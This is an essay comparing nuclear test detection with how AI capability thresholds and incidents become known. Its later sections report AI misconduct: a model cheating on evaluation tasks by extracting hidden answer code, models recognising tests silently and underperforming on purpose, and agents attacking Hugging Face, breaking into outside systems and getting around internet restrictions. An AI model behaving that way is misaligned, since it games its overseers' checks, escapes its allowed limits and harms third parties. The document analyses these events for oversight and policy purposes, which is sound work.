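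A ban on undeclared data centres is a categorical norm, so a government that found one would not have to worry that its rival had measured it differently, but it would still need to know whether the rival had found it too. Very large secret sites would presumably be rare, so a 5% error rate in detection would be far too high for the government to be confident of that.

A capability threshold can suffer from both problems. How much a model helps someone make a biological weapon is a matter of degree. If two governments run their own tests, one whose score is just over the line can't be sure the other's is too. Labelling the results "crossed" or "not crossed" doesn't help, since each government still knows how close its own score was.

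The governments could instead choose a test with a yes-or-no result, such as whether a novice completes a particular laboratory procedure with the model's help. The rule would then depend on how often such tests are wrong, and with the payoffs in the table an error rate of 10% is already too high. They could avoid both problems by agreeing to follow the published verdict of a single testing body. This would keep the line firm because they would act together even when the verdict was wrong, but they would then sometimes act against a developer whose model was harmless.

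## How visible a nuclear explosion is

A rule against an act holds up better when each government can count on the others having seen the act too. Nuclear explosions are reputed to meet this condition better than almost any other human act. How well they meet it depends mostly on where the bomb goes off, because air, rock and water let different traces reach outsiders.

### What an explosion gives off

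A nuclear explosion heats the bomb to tens of millions of degrees, compared with a few thousand for a chemical explosion. At that temperature, most of the energy leaves as X-rays. The surrounding air absorbs them within metres and starts to glow. A shock wave then moves ahead of this fireball and compresses the air until it glows too. This compressed air is opaque and cooler than the fireball, so the light dims until the shock weakens enough for the hotter interior to show through again.

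A light sensor records a nuclear explosion as two flashes, the second much longer than the first. After an explosion the size of Nagasaki's, the light dips at about 0.01 seconds and peaks again at about 0.15 seconds, too fast for the eye to separate the flashes. The interval is longer for larger explosions, so it also gives a rough estimate of the yield.

Fission also releases a burst of gamma rays and neutrons, most of it within a millionth of a second. This radiation can kill people near the bomb, but air absorbs it within a few kilometres, so distant ground stations never receive it.

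The explosion also pushes on whatever surrounds it. In rock, this produces seismic waves, and in air it produces sound too low for people to hear, which can travel thousands of kilometres. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mostly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. An earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slide past each other, usually produces stronger shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. This comparison can't tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, because both push on the rock in the same way.

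Finally, a nuclear explosion leaves debris. When uranium or plutonium nuclei split, they produce dozens of radioactive isotopes of lighter elements, such as barium, iodine and xenon. These decay at different rates, so their proportions show roughly when the fission happened. Reactors make many of the same isotopes, but in different proportions.

| Signature | Does a chemical explosion of equal yield have it? | Where it is weak or missing |
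|---|---|---|
| Double flash | No, only a single flash | Underground, deep underwater, in space |
| Burst of gamma rays and neutrons | No | Underground, underwater, beyond a few kilometres of air |
| Seismic waves and low-frequency sound | Yes | In a large cavity, in space |
| Radioactive debris from fission | No | In a well-sealed cavity |

Three of the four signatures are unique to nuclear explosions, but rock absorbs the flash and the radiation and may trap the debris. An underground nuclear explosion can therefore leave only the fourth signature, which chemical explosions also produce.

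### The 112th alert

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, in what is now Kazakhstan, and kept the test secret. In a collection of declassified documents on the test, Burr (2009) describes how the United States found out. On 3 September a weather aircraft carrying special filters flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians using a Geiger counter found radioactivity on the filters. This was the 112th alert from an American detection network that had been running routinely only since the spring, and the previous 111 had been caused by earthquakes and other natural events.

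On 9 September the head of the CIA reported "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific to President Truman, in a memo later featured in Foreign Policy. More aircraft went up to collect air. After a warning from Washington, the British flew north of Scotland without waiting for their next routine flight on 14 September, which could have missed the evidence. The US Navy checked rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. The air force's analysts concluded that a plutonium bomb had gone off between 27 and 30 August. Dating the explosion so precisely from dust and rain took a lot of work, and Cabinet (2009), an American arts magazine, complained that popular accounts make it sound easy.

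Some people still did not accept that the Soviet Union had the bomb. CIA analysts repeated on 20 September that it would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Modern War Institute mentions senior officials who "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the American monopoly was over, and who changed their minds only when they saw corroborating intelligence. Even Truman told a reporter in January 1953, just after leaving office, that he was not convinced the Russians had the bomb.

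Truman himself announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, 25 days after it took place. In his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), he gave no date for the test and did not explain how he knew about it. Burr thinks Stalin and his colleagues were probably stunned, since they had no idea that Washington was looking for fallout. For almost three weeks, the United States had evidence of a Soviet explosion without Moscow knowing. Truman's announcement made the explosion common knowledge, although Moscow did not admit to any test in its reply and tried to suggest that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

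### A double flash that nobody claimed

On 22 September 1979, an ageing American satellite called Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. The Vela satellites were meant to detect secret nuclear tests, and the timing of the double flash was consistent with an explosion of a few kilotons.

The other evidence was poor. Aircraft searched for debris and found none, and the satellite's two light sensors disagreed about how bright the flash had been. A White House panel of scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and that the sensors had detected sunlight reflected off the fragments. Scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, partly because of underwater sounds recorded at about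 the right time. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb there.

The cause of the flash is still disputed. In 2018 the physicists Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep slaughtered soon after the flash was strong evidence of a nuclear test. Israel has not confirmed carrying out a test. The White House had reasons to prefer the meteoroid explanation, since proof of an Israeli test would have put it under pressure to punish an ally.

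In 1949, debris was enough to persuade the experts, though not every official. In 1979, a double flash was not enough without debris, even though it is a highly distinctive signal. Observers usually need a second kind of evidence before they all believe the first, and there is very little to find in an empty ocean.

### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space, but not underground. This division roughly matches the table of signatures. Light, radiation or fallout could reveal a secret test above ground. To detect underground tests, the United States and the Soviet Union would have had to rely on seismology, which at the time could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake.

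The obvious remedy was to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor, but the Soviet government saw inspectors as potential spies. By early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist.

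A made-up example shows roughly how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose a year brings 50 unexplained tremors, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. With three inspections, they have about a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site. With seven, the chance is about 55%. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. But it would take 46 inspections to be certain of visiting a test site, and the arithmetic gives no reason to settle on any particular smaller number.

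The possibility of muffling a test made the quarrel worse. A bomb packed into solid rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If it explodes in the middle of a large enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside, and the walls give a little and spring back. Seismologists call this muffling decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a study by the US National Academies in which the best result on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The study expected a factor of only 20 to 40 for hard rock. The record test had a yield of about 400 tons, so from a distance it would have looked like about six tons. American engineers carried it out in a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion.

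Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that a country could hide an explosion of roughly one kiloton in a cavity about 20 metres in radius. It would have to remove some 33,500 cubic metres of rock, enough to fill about 13 Olympic swimming pools, without anyone noticing what the cavity was for. A long tunnel would be easier to dig but would weaken the seismic waves only five- to tenfold. Even if no seismometer registers the test, vaporised material may seep out through cracks and reveal it, which is why a thick layer of salt is the best place to hide one.

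Opponents and supporters of a full test ban could therefore both make an honest technical case. According to Daley, opponents assumed that a cheating country would find suitable geology and make no mistakes, while supporters stressed how hard it was to hide a test and how serious the consequences of being caught would be.

### What the global network can detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provided for a worldwide monitoring network, which the treaty's organization (CTBTO) runs from Vienna. CTBTO (2026) lists 307 of the 337 planned facilities as certified. They check for waves in rock, water and air, and for radioactive particles and gases in the air. The network has no satellites for detecting flashes, so governments that want to detect them need their own satellites.

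The network can identify explosions down to about 500 tons, which *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2026) puts at two to three percent of the yield of the 1945 bombs. Floyd heads the organisation and has an interest in praising the network, but it did well in an early trial. In October 2006, when the network was far from complete, North Korea set off its first nuclear device, which yielded less than a kiloton. Seismic stations detected the explosion at once, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada found traces of xenon from it.

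Seismologists can detect explosions much smaller than 500 tons near an old test site, because they can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions there. Liang cites two experts at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory who think the network could detect an explosion of a few tons or less at such a site.

A cavity in rock can muffle an explosion and make it harder to detect. If the cavity cut the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would look like one of 500 tons. But by Kitov's rule of thumb, even a 10-kiloton explosion would need a cavity about 86 metres across, and nobody is known to have fully muffled an explosion that large. The realistic worry is hidden tests of up to about a kiloton.

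### Two tremors near Lop Nur

Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had exploded a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He added that China had been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the charge groundless and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own testing.

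Floyd answered the same day. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA, quotes him saying that the network had detected nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February, another American official gave the exact time, 09:18 GMT, and a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd then reported that the network had detected two very small seismic events around that time, 12 seconds apart, which were far too weak for anyone to determine the cause from those data. His two statements are compatible, since a network can record a tremor too weak to identify, but the second was less reassuring.

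Independent experts could not determine whether it was a test either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But it had a good recording from only one station, and natural earthquakes can look the same from a single direction. Its scientist Ben Dando told NPR (2026) that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" of a test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing in satellite images to support or disprove the allegation.

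Before he knew the alleged time, Kitov searched three days of the network's recordings for signals that resembled those of 76 known events in the region. He found 30 candidates that an analyst would still need to confirm, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. His results show that small tremors are not unusual in that part of China, but they don't show what happened at 09:18.

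SWP, a German institute that advises the government in Berlin, gives the most confident outside reading in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026). SWP multiplies the American estimate of 10 tons, which assumes no muffling, by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. This assumes the muffling that the calculation is supposed to help establish. SWP also treats the second tremor as the collapse of the cavity after the explosion. This is possible, but the collapse would have happened at the site of the explosion, and the CTBTO's approximate positions for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart. Either the positions are badly off, which is quite likely for signals this faint, or the explanation is wrong. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

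In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, Christopher Ford (2026), who once held DiNanno's job, finds the American claim highly credible for a different reason. He notes that officials spoke of several tests and of preparations for them, which they couldn't have learned from seismometers, so they must have had secret intelligence as well. He adds that the State Department had already complained, in a report written before June 2020, about heavy digging at the test site and about China often blocking data from the monitoring stations on its territory. His point is fair, but outsiders would have to trust evidence they can't see. Ford is also not a neutral judge, since he favours small American tests in response.

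The dispute is still open more than six years after the event. The 1996 treaty provides for on-site inspections that might have helped resolve it, but they can begin only once the treaty enters into force. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled explosions, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*.

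The rule itself is precise. The comprehensive ban has no minimum yield, and as most governments understand it, it forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction and allows experiments that stop short of one. The United States has carried out 34 of the permitted experiments since 1992, and SWP compares the fission energy in each to a tenth of a milligram of TNT. A forbidden test can also be tiny. Ford mentions Soviet experiments inside steel vessels that could contain the equivalent of 50 kilograms of TNT. A seismologist in another country can't tell which side of the line a test in such a vessel fell on, so even a precise line can be of little use to other governments.

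### The same ten tons on a battlefield

The American estimate for an unmuffled explosion in June 2020 was ten tons, which is also the yield of the weakest version of the W54 warhead. If a soldier fired this version at an enemy company, the explosion would be far below the global network's detection limit, but the attack would be evident without the network. Anyone within a couple of hundred metres would receive a deadly dose of radiation, and army doctors would soon be treating burns and radiation sickness together. The soil would contain fresh fission products. The victims' government could invite foreign laboratories to take samples and would have strong reasons to do so.

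A government that tests a nuclear weapon in a cavity wants nobody to know, while one that fires a nuclear weapon in a war is usually trying to stop an army or frighten an enemy into giving way. It can't frighten an enemy with an explosion that passes for an accident. It is also usually clear who attacked, because the two sides are already fighting and someone has seen the missile or the aircraft.

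The same evidence can be used to disprove false reports of a nuclear explosion. When the port of Beirut blew up in 2020, some people online saw the white cloud over the city and called it a nuclear bomb. The rumour did not last, because there was no radioactivity and no double flash. If a government falsely accused its enemy of nuclear use, independent investigators could disprove the claim by taking a soil sample.

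The cases from 1949, 1979 and 2020 that cast doubt on whether nuclear explosions are unmistakable all concern tests or suspected tests. They help explain why the norm against testing is weaker than the nuclear threshold. They provide little evidence about whether outsiders could miss a nuclear attack on people on land. If a bomb were smuggled into a city by boat or truck and exploded, any doubt would be about who had sent it.

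### At sea and in orbit

An attack at sea with a very small nuclear weapon would lack most of the signs that make nuclear use obvious. If a nuclear depth charge sank a submarine in the middle of an ocean, the water would absorb the flash and the radiation. The crew would be dead, and nobody else would have been there. The navy that lost the submarine might prefer not to reveal where it was. The loss could also look like an accident, since submarines sometimes sink that way.

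Sound carries very well in the ocean, so the explosion would probably be detected. When the Argentine submarine San Juan was lost in November 2017, two of the CTBTO's underwater listening stations picked up the noise, but analysts took about a week to report it and searchers took a year to find the wreck. Analysts also could not tell from sound alone whether the explosion came from a small nuclear charge or a large chemical one. They would need fission products collected from the water, and if the wrecked submarine was nuclear-powered, it could be leaking its own. The attacker might therefore be able to deny everything for weeks.

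A bomb exploded in space produces no ordinary double flash and no sound, because there is no air to carry a shock wave. But there is also no air to absorb the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, which the Vela satellites originally carried detectors for, so even a small explosion would be hard to hide. A big one would be obvious to everyone. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, which lit up the sky over Hawaii and disabled several satellites over the following months.

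This case is relevant today because DiNanno also accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon that could be put into orbit to attack satellites. If Russia used one in a war, governments with the right sensors would know within minutes that the explosion was nuclear and have a good idea who was responsible. The attack would by definition cross the nuclear threshold, but it might not kill anyone directly, and it would not destroy a city or give anyone radiation sickness. Washington could be certain of what had happened but unsure whether other governments would treat the loss of some satellites as the end of the tradition of non-use that began after Nagasaki.

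## How a crossing shows in AI

If Russia set off a nuclear weapon in orbit, other governments would soon know what had happened, even if they disagreed about how seriously to take it. When an AI model acquires a dangerous skill, there is no explosion for others to detect. The developer tests the model for days or weeks and then decides whether it has passed a line the developer itself drew, and everyone else usually learns the result from a company blog post.

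Crossing a line is much easier to notice when the line limits what an AI system does rather than what it is capable of doing. If a system breaks into another company's computers, for example, there is a victim.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. The top grade in cybersecurity is Critical, one above High. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

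OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's system card describes this as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. After more tests, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model. Two days later it released Astra, with a *Safety overview* (2026) that also called the model Critical. Crossing the line led OpenAI to strengthen safeguards and restrict access to the most advanced hacking skills, but not to withhold the model.

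Nobody can say what day Astra crossed the line. In 1949, American analysts used dust and rainwater to date a secret Soviet nuclear explosion to within four days. OpenAI had complete access to Astra, but could report only when the company began to suspect a crossing and when it concluded that one had happened.

The evidence came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. An outsider might ask whether this amounts to "many" critical systems. OpenAI may well have more evidence, but unpublished evidence doesn't help a government check the claim.

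Reporters learned of the designation at a company briefing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI itself had also told Axios in August that Astra might be Critical. There is some reason to believe such an announcement because it brings the company delays and restrictions, though it can also advertise a powerful product. It is harder to trust a company that says its model has not crossed a line.

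### Doubt counts differently at Anthropic

The American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing a new kind.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had passed CB-1, so it treated the model as having passed. It judged that Mythos 5 had not passed CB-2, but placed it near the threshold and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic therefore counted doubt as a crossing for CB-1 but not for CB-2. This is defensible, since Anthropic already had the safeguards that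 CB-1 calls for and added more because of its concerns about CB-2. But a foreign government would need to know how Anthropic treats doubt to understand either judgment.

The evidence on CB-2 was mixed. In an exercise about protecting a crop from disease, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 did better than all three teams with specialists. But reviewers rarely found the model's ideas new, and it sometimes went ahead with plans whose flaws it had already identified. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the final decision.

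Anthropic has since reached similar verdicts on other models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and in September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the September decision and found that most of it came from exercises in which people assessed the model's strategic judgement and expert ideas. Outsiders would struggle to repeat those exercises because they would need the experts and a version of the model without its safeguards.

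Anthropic had also recently changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old version covered assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it also says Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances. That sounds closer to the old wording than to the new one. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old line is arguable, but rewording a threshold can change whether a model crosses it, even if the model stays the same.

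Karnofsky (2024) anticipated this difficulty in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Easy tests and vague thresholds work well enough while models are far from the line, because a model that fails an easy test is safe under almost any reading of the threshold. Once models pass the easy tests, the vague wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. He proposed pairing each threshold with the hardest test anyone could practically run, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If it can, people should assume it has the dangerous skill too.

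Two governments could both recognise the result of a test like that. It would also be slow and expensive. Karnofsky grants that a model might pass in a controlled setting without adding much to the danger in the real world.

### One model, three measurements

Clearer wording doesn't help much if nobody can agree on the measurement. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of coding tasks at more than 100.

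GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended heavily on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
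| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Attempts that involve cheating can be counted as failures, because the model has not done the task, or as successes, because finding a way to cheat also takes skill. Discarding them seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

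Suppose two governments had agreed on a line at a time horizon of 40 hours, one working week. The same test runs give estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol both far below and far above that line, with the highest about 24 times the lowest. Anthropic wrote in June that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a 24-fold increase takes about a year and a half.

The dispute over China's alleged test at Lop Nur involves a gap of similar size, since a muffled explosion could have been 20 to 40 times larger than it appeared. That uncertainty would not matter for the nuclear threshold, but whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends entirely on where it falls on the scale.

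METR still had to give a verdict, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This method is sensible if progress is steady, but it would work badly for a model that had jumped ahead of the trend, which is when a warning would matter most.

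OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before it was published. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but tells readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

A similar dispute arose over Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model, both published on the day of its release. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what information it keeps between moves. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model writes. The higher score came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with that second harness even when its reasoning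 setting was turned off.

OpenAI had made the case for such a harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound, because customers use its models with those settings on. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the developer's harness to find out what a model can do with its own developer's tools. For a line around dangerous skills, the score with the developer's harness seems more relevant, because an attacker would use whatever set-up worked best.

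The public mostly heard the larger number. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

### Steps or a slope

That is still a big difference between two models from one company. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". It also noticed that within single games, a leading model usually played about as efficiently as a person once it had worked out the rules, a pattern that looked almost binary. If dangerous skills arrive in this way, a capability threshold might be sharper than its critics expect.

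Broader measures show gradual improvement. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. The leading model scored about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, when Astra came out. The last increase is about 16 points a year, roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the trend since September 2024. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos 5 departed from the historical trend by about as much as an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had. Anthropic took this as evidence that progress was not self-reinforcing.

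Both observations can be true. Imagine a test in which a model passes only if it gets ten steps right in a row:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The skill in the left-hand column improves gradually, while the score on the right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. An index that averages many tests of different difficulty smooths out such climbs.

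This is mildly good news for OpenAI's Critical threshold, because carrying out a whole cyberattack also takes many steps. A model might go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding within a year. But the threshold's definition gives no success rate, so one evaluator could decide that a model has the capability when it succeeds 35% of the time, while another requires 90%.

Even a near-perfect score may not settle whether a model has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached AGI, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove this. The Modern War Institute anticipated this kind of doubt when it predicted a "delayed and iterative process of acceptance" for superintelligence.

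### Models that recognise a test

A nuclear bomb explodes the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. The result shows that models can spot a test when asked to look for one, which is different from noticing one unprompted.

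Models may also notice that they are being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned this unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone relying on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

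Donnelly and colleagues then trained a Chinese open-weight model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of tools that read a model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict the sign. The model printed it mostly for exam-style questions, including 99.7% of those in one multiple-choice exam, but for only 5% of one set of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case for the tools, so the tools' failure is discouraging.

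It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled a simulated robot in hazardous tasks. Their reasoning showed that they suspected a test in 19% of cases where they responded only once, and in 6% of cases where they could see the results of their actions and continue. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of this suspicion on outcomes, though one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. In one case the model reasoned that refusing to pour a liquid might be the right answer, but guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured it.

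Anthropic tried to suppress Mythos 5's internal signals of being in a test. With one signal suppressed, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved somewhat more. But some meaningless signals that Anthropic used as a control affected misbehaviour about as much, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Anthropic also had an older Claude model search 2,440 test records for signs that Mythos 5 had deliberately underperformed. Nine looked suspicious enough for a researcher to read, and in two, Mythos 5 indicated that it would not try its hardest at a harmful task.

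A model that hides a skill during tests can cross a capability threshold without its developer noticing. METR worries that models could hide misbehaviour too. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because OpenAI caught the cheating. METR would be more concerned if later models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

### From the event to the announcement

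A crossing is easier to observe when the line concerns conduct, and several AI systems crossed such a line in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its incident report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

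Other disclosures followed. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also disclosed that an agent had got around its internet restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India.

| Event | Date | Public by | Disclosed by | Delay |
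|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July | Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic | Up to three or four months |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer 2026 | 25 September | OpenAI | Probably weeks |
| An OpenAI agent gets around internet restrictions | 20 September 2026 | 25 September | OpenAI | At most 5 days |
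| First Soviet nuclear test, for comparison | 29 August 1949 | 23 September | US government | 25 days |

Most of these delays are no longer than the one in 1949. The larger difference is who made the announcement. Truman could reveal the Soviet test because American aircraft had collected the evidence without Moscow's help. In three of the four AI cases, the public found out because the developer chose to disclose the incident. The table also omits undisclosed incidents, so it probably understates the usual delay.

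The Hugging Face case has no close nuclear parallel. A government that fires a nuclear weapon in a war knows it has done so, but this attack was public for four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Whether an accident can serve as a demonstration

The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone at once what a nuclear weapon was. An AI event might likewise make a danger so plain that governments recognise a line they had not seen before. The Hugging Face attack has come closest to doing this so far.

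The attack changed what people did. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the attack and Astra's skills as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks. Axios reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI companies, but according to Axios that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it is weaker evidence of the attack's influence.

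OpenAI also built a new test that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, though a model that detected the test would also have made no attempts.

There is little doubt about the basic facts, because OpenAI, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, all published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But people can disagree about what the attack demonstrated, whereas after Hiroshima there was no similar doubt about what kind of weapon had destroyed the city. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which makes it look like a failure to secure a test. To someone who fears that AI systems will act against their developers' wishes, hundreds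 of agents attacking a company without orders looks like an early case of that. The first interpretation would support a rule about how companies run hacking tests, and the second a rule about which models they may build at all.

The incidents suggest one fairly clear line: no AI system should break into an outsider's computers unless a person with the authority to order it has done so. The rule is all-or-nothing, it doesn't depend on a test score, and the victim has a reason to report a violation. It resembles a limit on use more than any capability threshold does.

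But AI systems crossed this line several times within a few months, whereas the nuclear tradition grew because nobody used another bomb after Nagasaki. A tradition could still begin after the latest breach, just as the nuclear one began after bombs had destroyed two cities. Companies would then have to accept that a misconfigured test doesn't excuse a breach, even when it did cause the breach.

Victims would also have trouble proving a violation, because criminals and governments often break into computers, and more of them now use AI to do it. Hugging Face could see that something had got into its systems, but showing that no person had ordered the break-in probably required OpenAI's own records.

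## A few states or many firms

Hugging Face had many suspects, since many criminals, companies and governments know how to break into computers. A country hit by a nuclear weapon would have at most nine, all of them governments whose own cities could be hit in return. Perhaps the nuclear line has held because so few states can cross it. If so, an AI line that dozens of companies can cross may not last, even if it is clear.

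### From one nuclear state to nine

The United States was the only nuclear-armed state in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel probably had a bomb by about 1967, though it has never admitted this. India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. North Korea followed in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. In 1963 President John Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but they spread much more slowly.

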